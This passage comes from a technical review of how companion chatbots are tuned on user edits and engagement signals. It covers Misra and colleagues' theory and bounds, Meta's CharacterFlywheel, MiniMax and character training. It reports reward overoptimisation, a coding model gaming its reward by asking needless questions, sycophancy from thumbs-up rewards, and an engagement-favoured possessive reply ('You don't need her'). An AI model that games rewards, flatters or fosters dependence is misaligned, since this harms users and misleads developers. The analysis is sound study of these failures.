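Multiplying out gives $\pi^*(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x,y) = \pi^*(y' \mid x)\, q(y \mid x,y')$. If the bot draws its replies from $\pi^*$, users turn $y$ into $y'$ exactly as often as they turn $y'$ into $y$. Summing both sides over $y$ reduces the right-hand side to $\pi^*(y' \mid x)$, so editing changes individual replies but not the overall mix. Repeated editing would therefore settle at the optimal policy.

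In the test case, users change 20% of phone call replies to the possessive reply and 2% of possessive replies to the phone call. The mix stops changing when the possessive reply is ten times as common, at 90.9% to 9.1%, because edits in each direction then affect 1.8% of all replies. The possessive reply reaches this share even though 80% of users who got the phone call left it alone.

The KL-regularised optimum is also 91%, but only if $\beta = 0.156$. Misra and colleagues assume that a suitable $\beta$ exists and that the developer knows it. If the developer chose $\beta = 1$ instead, the target would be 0.4%, users' edits would still lead to 91%, and the proofs that rely on the balance equation would not apply. The paper gives an example in which a suitable $\beta$ always exists, but the users in that example ignore the bot's draft when they write their own version.

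The second part of the assumption is that users turn any draft into the single best reply with a probability of at least $\gamma$. This leads to the contraction lemma, which uses the total variation distance between two policies. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of replies, so it runs from 0 to 1. If $q \circ \pi$ is the mix of replies after users have edited what $\pi$ wrote, then

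$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi^* \rVert_{\text{TV}} \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\, \lVert \pi - \pi^* \rVert_{\text{TV}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$ and a starting distance of 0.8, one round of editing leaves a distance of at most 0.56. Ten rounds leave at most $0.8 \times 0.7^{10}$, or about 0.02. The distance shrinks because users turn any draft into the best reply at least 30% of the time. This holds whether the drafts come from $\pi$ or $\pi^*$, so the two sets of edited replies can differ only in the remaining 70%.

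A company could run each round by training the model on the edited replies with SFT, deploying it and logging the next edits. Misra and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches the optimum if each round collects enough data. With $\gamma = 0.3$, their schedule roughly doubles the number of edits each round, so the tenth round needs about 600 times as many as the first.

For a chatbot, $\gamma$ is probably tiny. It can't exceed the share of imperfect drafts that users change. If users edit 2% of them, ten rounds are guaranteed, at best, to reduce a distance of 0.8 to 0.65. The user must also produce the best reply word for word, which is unlikely for anything longer than a sentence or two.

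### From edits to preference pairs

DPO assumes that people choose between two replies according to the Bradley-Terry formula. It isn't obvious that edits follow this formula, since the user writes one of the replies. Misra and colleagues show that they do if the balance equation holds.

A pair containing $y$ and $y'$ can enter the log in two ways. Either the bot wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the bot wrote $y'$ and the user changed it to $y$. Dividing the probability of the first by that of the second gives

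$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, q(y \mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \pi^*(y \mid x)} = e^{(c(x,y) - c(x,y'))/\beta}$$

The first step uses the balance equation. The second inserts the formula for $\pi^*$, after which the reference probabilities cancel. The probability that $y'$ is the preferred reply is therefore

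$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

The main text of the paper omits the division by $\beta$, but its appendix includes it, and the test case shows that the appendix is right. The bot writes the phone call 1,000 times as often as the possessive reply, and users are ten times as likely to rewrite the phone call, so the possessive reply wins 10,000 pairs for each one it loses, or 99.99% of them. With $\beta = 0.156$, the formula also gives 99.99% if it includes the division, but 81% if it doesn't.

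The experiments also use a different loss from the one in the theorem about DPO. The theorem's version omits $\beta$ and would learn the optimal ratio of ten to one in the test case. The standard loss, used in the experiments, multiplies the log-ratios by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values tried, the log-ratios must be larger to fit the same data, and a perfect fit would make the possessive reply $10^{37}$ times as probable as the phone call. Real training stops long before that, at a point the theorem doesn't describe.

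DPO also gets no training signal from replies that users leave unedited. When $y' = y$, the two log-ratios are identical and the loss stays at 0.69 whatever the policy does, so the 80% of users who accepted the phone call would have no influence on the result. SFT, by contrast, treats each unedited reply as an example to copy.

### Three bounds

Misra and colleagues prove one bound for each way of using the log. The shortfall is the difference in $J_\beta$ between the tuned policy and $\pi^*$. In each bound, $n$ is the number of recorded edits, $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall that the developer will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The set $\Pi$ contains every policy that the model could represent, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains every cost function under consideration. The symbols $O$ and $\Omega$ omit constant factors.

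SFT learns to imitate the replies as users left them, which is the mix after one round of editing. The main form of its guarantee is

$$\text{shortfall} \le \varepsilon + O\big((1-\gamma)\, D(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi^*)\big) \quad \text{if} \quad n \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the average total variation distance over contexts. More data shrinks $\varepsilon$ but not the other term. In the test case, SFT on an unlimited number of edits would produce the possessive reply 20% of the time, still far from the 91% that counts as optimal. The bound can also be too loose to be informative. With a remaining distance of 0.56, the paper's conversion from distance to cost allows up to 1.12 times the largest possible edit cost in extra editing.

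DPO has no such permanent error, but it needs good coverage. Leaving out terms for the size of the costs, the full proof requires

$$n \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{pref}}^2\, \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{s^2\, \varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The coverage constant $C_{\text{pref}}$ limits how much worse the model's implied preferences can be on replies the tuned policy writes than on the recorded pairs. If $C_{\text{pref}}$ doubles, the developer needs four times as many edits. (The short version of the theorem omits the square on this constant.) The factor $s$ is the smallest slope of $\sigma$ that can occur, and it shrinks exponentially as policies move away from the reference model.

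One step of this proof assumes that every user's version in the recorded pairs came from $\pi^*$, regardless of the bot's draft. Under the balance equation, this is true only if users ignore the draft. Real users usually keep most of it, as the doctors and scribes in Yao and colleagues' study did. Defining $C_{\text{pref}}$ directly on the recorded pairs would repair the proof, but the constant could then be much larger, because pairs of near-identical replies provide little information about other replies.

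The third method trains a model to predict the edit cost of any reply and then tunes the policy to lower that cost. It is sufficient to have

$$n \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta) + \bar{C}_*^{\,2}\, d\, \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad \bar{C}_*^{\,2} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

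The Eluder dimension $d$ measures how hard it is to predict the cost of new replies from those already seen, and it is small for simple cost functions. The coverage constant $\bar{C}_*^{\,2}$ compares the reference model with only the optimal policy. In the test case it is 827, because the optimal policy mostly gives a reply that the reference model almost never wrote. If the reference model had given each reply half the time, the constant for the same optimal policy would be 1.7.

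This method also needs pessimism, for the same reason that Jaques and colleagues used the lowest of five estimates in 2020. If two cost functions fit the log equally well but predict costs of 1 and 5 for an untried reply, the method uses 5. Finding the highest plausible cost for every reply is impractical for a large model. But the proof doesn't use the balance equation, so it requires the weakest assumptions about how people edit.

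These bounds are more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how many edits are needed. None of them gives a realistic number, because $\log |\Pi|$ is about 89 billion if $\Pi$ includes every setting of 8 billion 16-bit weights. The bounds favour SFT when users fix a reply completely in one go, DPO when edits are partial but coverage is good, and cost-based tuning when edit costs follow a simple pattern.

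### Tests with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested some of these predictions on the two tasks that Gao and colleagues designed, summarising articles and writing emails. The chatbot was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and Qwen 3 32B, another open model, simulated the user. Qwen edited drafts according to a hidden list of preferences that depended on the kind of article. "Strong" users applied the whole list to every draft, while "weak" users applied a random part of it. The logs held 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails, collected separately from each kind of user.

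Each tuned chatbot then wrote 200 drafts for strong users. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, over three runs. This ratio can exceed 1 because users may add text. The columns show which users supplied the training data.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
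| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SFT behaved as its theorem suggests. It cut the editing of summaries by 43% after training on strong users' edits but hardly at all after training on weak users' edits, which fix only part of what is wrong. DPO did better than SFT on both tasks when trained on data from weak users.

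With strong users' summaries, however, DPO made the chatbot worse than it had been before tuning (1.08 against 0.95, a difference larger than the margins of error). The theory doesn't explain this. One possible cause is that DPO often produced models that repeated themselves up to the length limit. The researchers cut off such repetition before measuring, for all methods, but some would have remained for the user to delete. They also chose the training settings by the probability each model assigned to held-out edits, and Tang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such scores predict how well a model writes.

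The early ensemble trains one model on the DPO and SFT losses together. It reduced the editing of summaries by 78% with strong users' data and 62% with weak users' data, far more than either loss alone. Meta had already found, as had Razin and colleagues, that an SFT term can stop DPO from making preferred replies less likely, which may explain the improvement here. But the early ensemble did not reduce the editing of emails when it was trained on weak users' data.

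The late ensemble keeps the SFT, DPO and early-ensemble models separate and learns which to use from live edits. For each draft $t$, it picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

where $N$ is how often it has used that model and $C$ is the total edit cost so far. The second term favours models that it has seldom tried, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly. Misra and colleagues recommend this method because it had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, but its lead was negligible (0.159 against 0.161 for the early ensemble). The early ensemble did better in three of the four settings.

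When the researchers replaced the test user with Llama 3.3 70B, the results were similar. This changed the editor but not the hidden preferences, so it doesn't show how a chatbot would handle people who want something different. The researchers did not run the cost-based method because it was hard to implement, and they left a study with human users to future work.

### An older theory with a weaker assumption

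Tucker, Brantley and colleagues published a theory of learning from edits in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (2024), though Misra and colleagues wrote a year later that they knew of no earlier one. It adapts a framework that Shivaswamy and Joachims developed for search engines and similar systems in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012). The theory concerns online training, in which the model changes as edits arrive.

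In this framework, each reply has a value $R(x,y)$ to the user, which the system never observes. An edit need only close some fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the bot's reply and the best one, $y^{\text{best}}$, with an allowance $\xi$ for edits that fall short:

$$R(x,y') - R(x,y) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[R(x,y^{\text{best}}) - R(x,y)\big] - \xi$$

If the bot's reply is worth 6, the user's version 8 and the best reply 10, the edit closes half the gap, so $\alpha = 0.5$ and no allowance is needed. If the user's version is worth only 4, keeping $\alpha = 0.5$ requires an allowance of 4.

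Tucker and colleagues prove that after $T$ edits the average loss of value is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t + \frac{L_T}{\alpha T}$$

where $L_T$ measures the learner's total error in ranking the two versions. The second term can shrink with experience, and for simple linear models it halves when the number of edits quadruples. The first term remains for as long as users keep making bad edits. If one edit in 20 needs an allowance of 4 and the rest need none, it stays at 0.4. If half the edits do, it stays at 4, which is as large as the original gap.

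This theory doesn't require a balance between edits in opposite directions, and its "best" refers to value, not editing effort. But developers need an independent measure of value to know whether edits improve replies. Shivaswamy and Joachims had one for search, in the form of rankings by five assessors. They took records of 16 students answering questions with Google and moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list. According to the assessors' rankings, the new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. It was also reliable when researchers had secretly reversed Google's results.

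Edits to chatbots' text have less support of this kind. The physicians' edits to medical notes mentioned earlier, for example, did not measurably improve care. But Tucker and colleagues found that models trained with DPO on drafts paired with improved versions learned faster than models trained on pairs of model-written replies. This held on three standard tasks and for models with 124 million to 13 billion parameters.

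### What less editing is worth

Edit cost is a rough measure even of editing effort. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) timed four accounting experts as each corrected the same 200 answers. Character-level edit distance had a correlation of 0.68 with editing time, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation. A word-based measure, closer to the one in Misra and colleagues' experiments, had a correlation of only 0.42. In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used another set of logs and found correlations of 0.59 for ordinary edit distance and 0.69 for a version that gives extra weight to factual corrections.

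The ordinary measure doesn't distinguish errors that matter from those that don't. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a database command that should delete inactive accounts but lacks the condition limiting it to them. Restoring the condition adds about four tokens, and rewording a polite greeting could easily change more, but without the condition the command would delete every account.

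Real users sometimes overlook such errors, and simulated users may too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had models revise the answers with and without feedback. They then looked at cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error. A strong language model acting as judge preferred the corrected answer in 81% of these cases when a small model wrote the revisions, but in only 55% when a larger model did.

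Developers can also lower the edit cost without making the chatbot more helpful. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor's model began to ask unnecessary questions because the reward didn't penalise it for code it had not written. The rate at which it changed code would have kept falling steeply if the company had not noticed and adjusted the reward. A companion bot tuned on edit cost could similarly drift towards bland replies that users don't bother to rewrite.

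Pooling edits is also a problem when users want different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to judge feedback from real conversations, and it judged that only 47.9% should apply to everyone who asks the same question. One of their examples is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Suppose half of users rewrite every recipe with meat as a vegan one, and the other half do the reverse. If the reference model gives both kinds equally often, the optimal shared policy does the same, and users keep rewriting half the replies. A separate policy for each group would need no edits. Training on each person's own edits avoids this problem but leaves far less data for each model.

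### The guarantee applied to the possessive reply

In the test case, the possessive reply is optimal because users rewrite it less often, and it would remain optimal even if every user who received it became lonelier. Falling short of the optimum could therefore protect people. One pass of SFT would still suggest the phone call 80% of the time, whereas an algorithm closer to the theoretical optimum would suggest it 9% of the time.

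A developer could change the edit cost so that it also penalizes harmful replies. The optimal policy would then give the possessive reply less often, but users' edits would still settle where they did before, so the balance equation would generally fail. The bounds for SFT and DPO would then not apply to the new objective. The cost-based bound would still hold because it doesn't depend on that equation, but the cost-based method is the one method Misra and colleagues did not test.

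Even without such a penalty, ordinary conditions in a companion app could break each of the main assumptions:

| Assumption | Condition that would break it |
|---|---|
| Edits in opposite directions balance at the optimum | Users who dislike a reply leave instead of editing it |
| Any draft may become the best reply, with probability at least $\gamma$ | Most users never edit, or they change only a few words |
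| The model can represent the optimal policy | A small model can't write what its users write |
| The log covers what the tuned policy will say | Tuning favours replies that the old model almost never gave |
| The contexts and users' habits stay the same | The bot's new manner attracts different users |
| Contexts don't depend on the bot's earlier replies | Each reply influences what the user says next |

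The first condition matters a great deal in the test case. If the 2% of users who would have rewritten the possessive reply leave the app instead, no edits lead back to the phone call. Repeated training on the remaining users' edits would push the chatbot towards giving the possessive reply every time. The log would show less and less editing because it omits the people who left.

The last condition applies to almost any conversation. The theory treats each context as a fresh draw from $\rho$, which is reasonable for separate emails. But a user who is told "You don't need her" may call their sister less and talk to the bot more, and may then be less inclined to edit the next possessive reply. This change in the user would lower the expected edit cost without making the replies better for them.

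## 2024 to 2026: how user data shapes companion personalities

Meta has published the fullest account of how a company repeatedly trains companion bots on its users' chats. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven versions before it opened the service to the public in July 2024, and eight more by April 2025. Meta's stated goal was to increase engagement, whereas the goal in the theory of user edits is to reduce editing.

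### One training cycle

Training starts from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. After the public launch, a full cycle went roughly as follows:

1. Meta logs chats with the latest version and removes those that fail its privacy and safety checks. It then drops near-duplicates and adjusts the mix. At least 10% of the examples must be opening turns, and no character may supply more than 3%.
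2. Paid annotators read these chats or hold their own with the characters. They rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are, flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies according to guidelines.
3. Meta trains a reward model on the rankings, along with smaller models that predict users' reactions.
4. For each recorded context, a model writes several replies. Meta keeps the one with the highest score, provided that the score is above a threshold. This is called rejection sampling.
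5. Meta uses the replies it kept for SFT, together with safety examples and general training data.
6. A short round of DPO on a small set of preference pairs serves as a patch for urgent problems of safety and style.
7. Meta then runs reinforcement learning, in which the current model writes new replies to recorded contexts and the reward model scores them.
8. Meta compares the new version with the current one in an A/B test that lasts a week and usually gives each version 10% of the traffic.

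Most of this training is offline. The reward models, SFT and DPO all learn from fixed datasets, although Meta rebuilds the rejection-sampling data for every version to keep it recent. Only the reinforcement learning is online, and it still uses recorded conversation histories. The model learns to write one good next reply, with no information about how that reply would affect the rest of the conversation.

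### What happened to engagement

Meta measures engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days on which people use the product, and depth is the average amount of activity among those who use it at all:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of days on which user $i$ was active, and $S_i$ is that user's total activity during the test, such as messages sent. Depth alone can be misleading. Suppose 50 users send 2 messages a week and another 50 send 20, so depth is 11. If 25 of the light users leave, depth rises to 14 although nobody is chatting more. Breadth would fall, so the two figures need to be read together.

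The table shows the change in each measure for the eight versions developed after the launch. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's, first on chats with the public and then on internal chats.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, public | Reward-model win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
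| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but in their table only six did. Four (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) made statistically significant gains in both. Since Meta assigned users at random, these are solid results. If each gain carried over in full to the next version, depth would have risen by about three-quarters. But the tests lasted only a week, whereas Chai had followed new users for thirty days, and some of the extra chatting may have been curiosity about a bot that had changed.

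Some of the gain came from pictures rather than from the way the characters talked. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. Version 10 could send pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main cause of its further 2.1% rise.

The report lists well-being among the service's purposes but includes no measure of users' well-being. Its other measures describe the replies, such as their length, tone and formatting. As with Chai's tests, the gains could therefore reflect enjoyment, dependence or both.

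### How the characters changed

People who create a character write instructions for it, and early versions of Meta's chatbot often broke them. Meta tested this in chats where staff and other experts mildly challenged the characters, and a language model judged the replies. The share that violated the instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of chats, it fell less, from about 27% to 16% over all the versions.

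Version 7 had already reached 7.5% before the public launch, so the public's reactions can't explain most of the drop. Nie and colleagues credit the annotators, who marked violations and wrote a better reply when neither of the two options suited the character. These rewrites are the closest thing to user edits in Meta's process, but the annotators followed guidelines and had no personal stake in the conversation. The report doesn't separate the effect of the rewrites from that of the rankings.

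The tone of replies also changed. The share with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Needless refusals in public chats fell by more than half. According to the report's text, emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, and Meta then changed its guidelines and data to reduce it. The appendix figures don't show this jump. In those figures, 10% of replies had emojis in version 9, 20% in version 10, and 16 to 17% in versions 11 and 12.

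Less preaching and better obedience to instructions are often improvements, but they could also favor harmful replies. Suppose a user has told a character to act as a jealous partner, then mentions a quarrel with their sister. A judge that checks for violations of the instructions could mark down a reply that suggests calling her, while "Stay with me tonight. You don't need her" follows the instructions perfectly. Only the separate safety checks could then count against the possessive reply.

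### The failure of version 12

Version 12, from November 2024, is a clear case of reward overoptimisation. On public chats, its replies scored higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons, the highest rate of any version. On internal chats the rate was only 43.7%, and engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably.

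Meta responded by setting a limit of 65% on the reward-model win rate, with a target of around 60%. The report says that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on public chats and made the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above 65% and did very well. The gap between the two win rates better distinguishes the one failure, version 12, where it was 27 points, from the other versions, where it was no more than 11. Any such rule is still a guess, though, because only one version failed.

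Reward models for engaging conversation also go out of date quickly. One trained on rankings up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in October's live annotation chats 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. Adding October's rankings to the training data raised its accuracy to 64.4%. Nie and colleagues attribute the poor result to the way live conversations change.

Disagreement between people adds to the difficulty. In a separate experiment, a reward model's accuracy in predicting a single annotator's choices stayed at about 59% after training on public chats. On pairs where three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 67% to 71%.

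### Why Meta doesn't reward a thumbs up

Meta trained models to predict several user reactions to chatbot replies. The two most reliable models predicted whether the user would give a thumbs up and whether they would continue the chat within ten minutes. Both largely agreed with the main reward model, but Meta kept them out of reinforcement learning because it had found several biases that a policy could exploit.

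When a bot asks a clarifying question, users often don't rate the bot until it gives a full answer. A model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore favours long answers over useful questions. People also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the bot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so training on these ratings rewards flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

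Reactions also vary with the kind of chat. If users give more thumbs up in romantic role play than when they ask for pictures, a model can predict a thumbs up fairly well by detecting romantic role play, without evaluating the reply. Meta's models also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Users' reactions still influence the chatbot in another way, because Meta uses the two predictions as extra scores when it ranks replies for SFT. Like Chai's selection among candidates, this method can only choose from replies a model has already written, so it is gentler than reinforcement learning. But the training still aims for engagement, since annotators rank replies by how engaging they are and Meta judges each version by how much people use it.

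### Old conversations and copied habits

Meta also tested whether the recorded conversations used in reinforcement learning need to be recent. It trained two models from the same starting point, one on chats with the latest version and one on chats with earlier versions. Both models wrote new replies, so only the preceding conversations differed. The model trained on recent chats had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is likely because each version leads users into somewhat different conversations, so training on older chats prepares the new model for situations it will seldom encounter.

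The choice of training conversations can also tilt a bot towards one kind of relationship. Meta first identified difficult contexts by their low average reward scores. Long conversations tend to score low whatever their quality, so this method selected role play and romance four times too often. Meta now prefers contexts where the scores of several candidate replies differ widely, which suggests that the model can learn from them.

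Models also pick up the style of the conversations they are trained on. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so it could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They conclude that the model was copying the style of earlier turns and that training amplified this. Meta now cleans the conversations before training on them. Together with similar cleaning of the SFT data, this cut the overuse of phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" by 60%.

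The same thing could happen with edited replies, since an edit such as "You don't need her" stays in the chat history. A trainer might never use the edit as an example or in a preference pair, yet still use the chat containing it as context for reinforcement learning. The model would then practise continuing in a possessive voice. This is only a plausible risk, since Meta's experiment concerned emojis and its report doesn't discuss user edits.

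### MiniMax and the danger of averaging

MiniMax, the company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, interprets some of the same signals differently in its 2026 account of a model called M2-her. It found that people use the "Regenerate" button mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, because they want the perfect version of the scene and not necessarily because the reply was bad. Chai had labelled every regenerated reply as bad. If MiniMax is right, a model trained on such labels could learn to avoid the moments users care about most.

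MiniMax also found that unusual characters have small but loyal followings. If a model is tuned to please the average user, its characters become alike and those followers lose the unusual ones they liked. Tuning can amplify a majority preference just as it amplifies a bias towards agreement. Suppose that 70% of users prefer affectionate replies, 30% prefer sharp ones, and the reward model has no information about which group a user belongs to. If the reference model gives both kinds equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives affectionate replies 99.98% of the time. A reward model that takes the character's description as input could learn to make exceptions, but only if the data contains enough examples of unusual characters. Meta's cap of 3% per character helps by keeping the most popular characters from dominating the dataset.

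A new model can also do worse in an A/B test simply because it is different. When MiniMax replaced the model behind a character with a better one, people who had long histories with that character often felt that its voice had changed for the worse. MiniMax also needed a week or more to get a clear result from a test.

MiniMax built an automatic test in which models play both sides of a conversation for 100 turns and another model looks for errors. MiniMax reasons that people disagree about what makes a role-play reply great but mostly agree about what makes one wrong, such as confusing two characters or speaking on the user's behalf. MiniMax's M2-her came first overall and fifth on storytelling. The company says the test results closely track performance with real users, but gives no figure for this.

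MiniMax first trained M2-her on synthetic conversations, written by several models with different styles to keep the characters varied. It then used reinforcement learning on users' behaviour, including patterns in how they regenerate replies and how long they stay. The company discards signals attached to poor replies, corrects for differences between groups of users, and trusts the length of a session more than the number of turns. It stops training when replies become less varied, which often happens by the second pass through the data. Users' reactions arrive in batches between releases, although MiniMax calls the process online learning.

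Meta and MiniMax disagree about whether user behaviour is safe to use as a reward. Meta supports its caution with A/B tests and a documented failure. MiniMax has published no comparable experiment on its filtering, so it is unclear whether its filters remove the biases Meta found.

### What is known about Character.AI

Nie and colleagues call the methods of Character.AI, a popular companion service, opaque, but some outlines are public. In a 2024 statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said it would use other developers' models more and put more of its own resources into post-training. In *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models*, Pinkston (2025) reported that the company was tuning open models with user feedback and that engagement had risen significantly. Statsig, which supplies Character.AI's A/B testing software, says the text-model team measures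 success by signals such as engagement and safety. Chai works in a similar way and, according to the podcast Latent Space, deploys more than 100 models a week.

Character.AI also has its own family of models, called Kaiju. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) summarises a company post that describes them as efficient models for millions of conversations a day, with safety and engagement as priorities. The summary mentions SFT, reinforcement learning from user feedback and a safety classifier. This broadly resembles Meta's process, but it doesn't show whether Character.AI has had the same problems with users' reactions.

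### Writing the personality down first

A developer can also choose a chatbot's personality before any user reacts to it. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes this process, which the company calls character training and first used on Claude 3. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, such as a willingness to disagree with views that seem mistaken. Claude then wrote user messages that would bring out each trait, gave several replies to each message, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic trained a preference model on those rankings. No user or annotator judged the replies, although researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

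One of the traits describes wanting a warm relationship with people while making clear that Claude is an AI that can't develop deep or lasting feelings for them. Many people found Claude 3 more engaging than earlier models, but Anthropic wrote that "an excessive desire to be engaging seems like an undesirable character trait".

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's much longer description of how it wants its models to behave, develops this point. It says Claude should not encourage heavy use or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to. By this standard, "You don't need her" is a bad reply no matter how many users would choose it. The document describes Anthropic's intentions and does not measure Claude's effects on users.

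Anthropic has not released its training code. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a version that anyone can use and tested it on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote descriptions of 11 characters, each consisting of about ten statements. The characters included a loving one, a sarcastic one, a sycophantic one and one that gives harmful advice on purpose. For each character, training had two stages:

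1. A larger model read the description and answered a set of prompts in character. The model being tuned answered the same prompts without seeing the description. DPO then trained it to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
2. The tuned model wrote 10,000 texts about itself, such as a biography describing its values, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these texts reinforced the character.

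To test how deeply the tuning had changed the model, Maiya and colleagues had the original model answer a question as usual, then had the tuned model continue after the prompt "Tell me more". A classifier predicted which character was speaking. They reported its accuracy as an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
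| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After both stages, the models mostly stayed in character even though the previous turn was out of character. Meta's models picked up emojis in the same situation, so this kind of training might make a bot less likely to drift with the conversation. It might also make the bot resist a user's edits within a chat, which would annoy people who edit replies to change the character. The researchers did not test either possibility.

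Character training also held up better than a written instruction at the start of the chat when users told the model to stop playing a role. A judge model found the character-trained models' replies more coherent than the instructed models' in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. The judge was the same model that wrote the example answers, so it may have favoured text that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may introduce bias and say that human raters would strengthen the findings.

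The method worked for the harmful character as well as for the kind ones. It gives developers more control over personality than users' reactions do, but the result can be no better than the description. Developers also can't use it to find out whether people will like the character, which is the one thing Meta's tests measure well.

### Warmth at the expense of accuracy

Many users want a companion bot to be warm, and a developer could easily write warmth into its description. But Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that training a model to be warm can make it less reliable in ways that are easy to miss. The figures here come from the final version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), which appeared in *Nature* with an additional control experiment.

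The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They told GPT-4o to preserve the meaning and the facts, and checked a sample of 50 replies. They then used SFT to train five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, and asked the trained models factual questions with known answers.

| Test | Increase in wrong answers (percentage points) |
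|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, a relative increase of about 60%. This average is well below the 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's summary. The gap between the warm and original models was larger when users sounded vulnerable, growing to 11.9 points when they expressed sadness. It was 11 points when users suggested a wrong answer, so the warm models were also more sycophantic.

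Further tests by Ibrahim and colleagues made other explanations less likely. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the resulting error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Simply instructing a model to be warm caused similar but fewer and less consistent errors.

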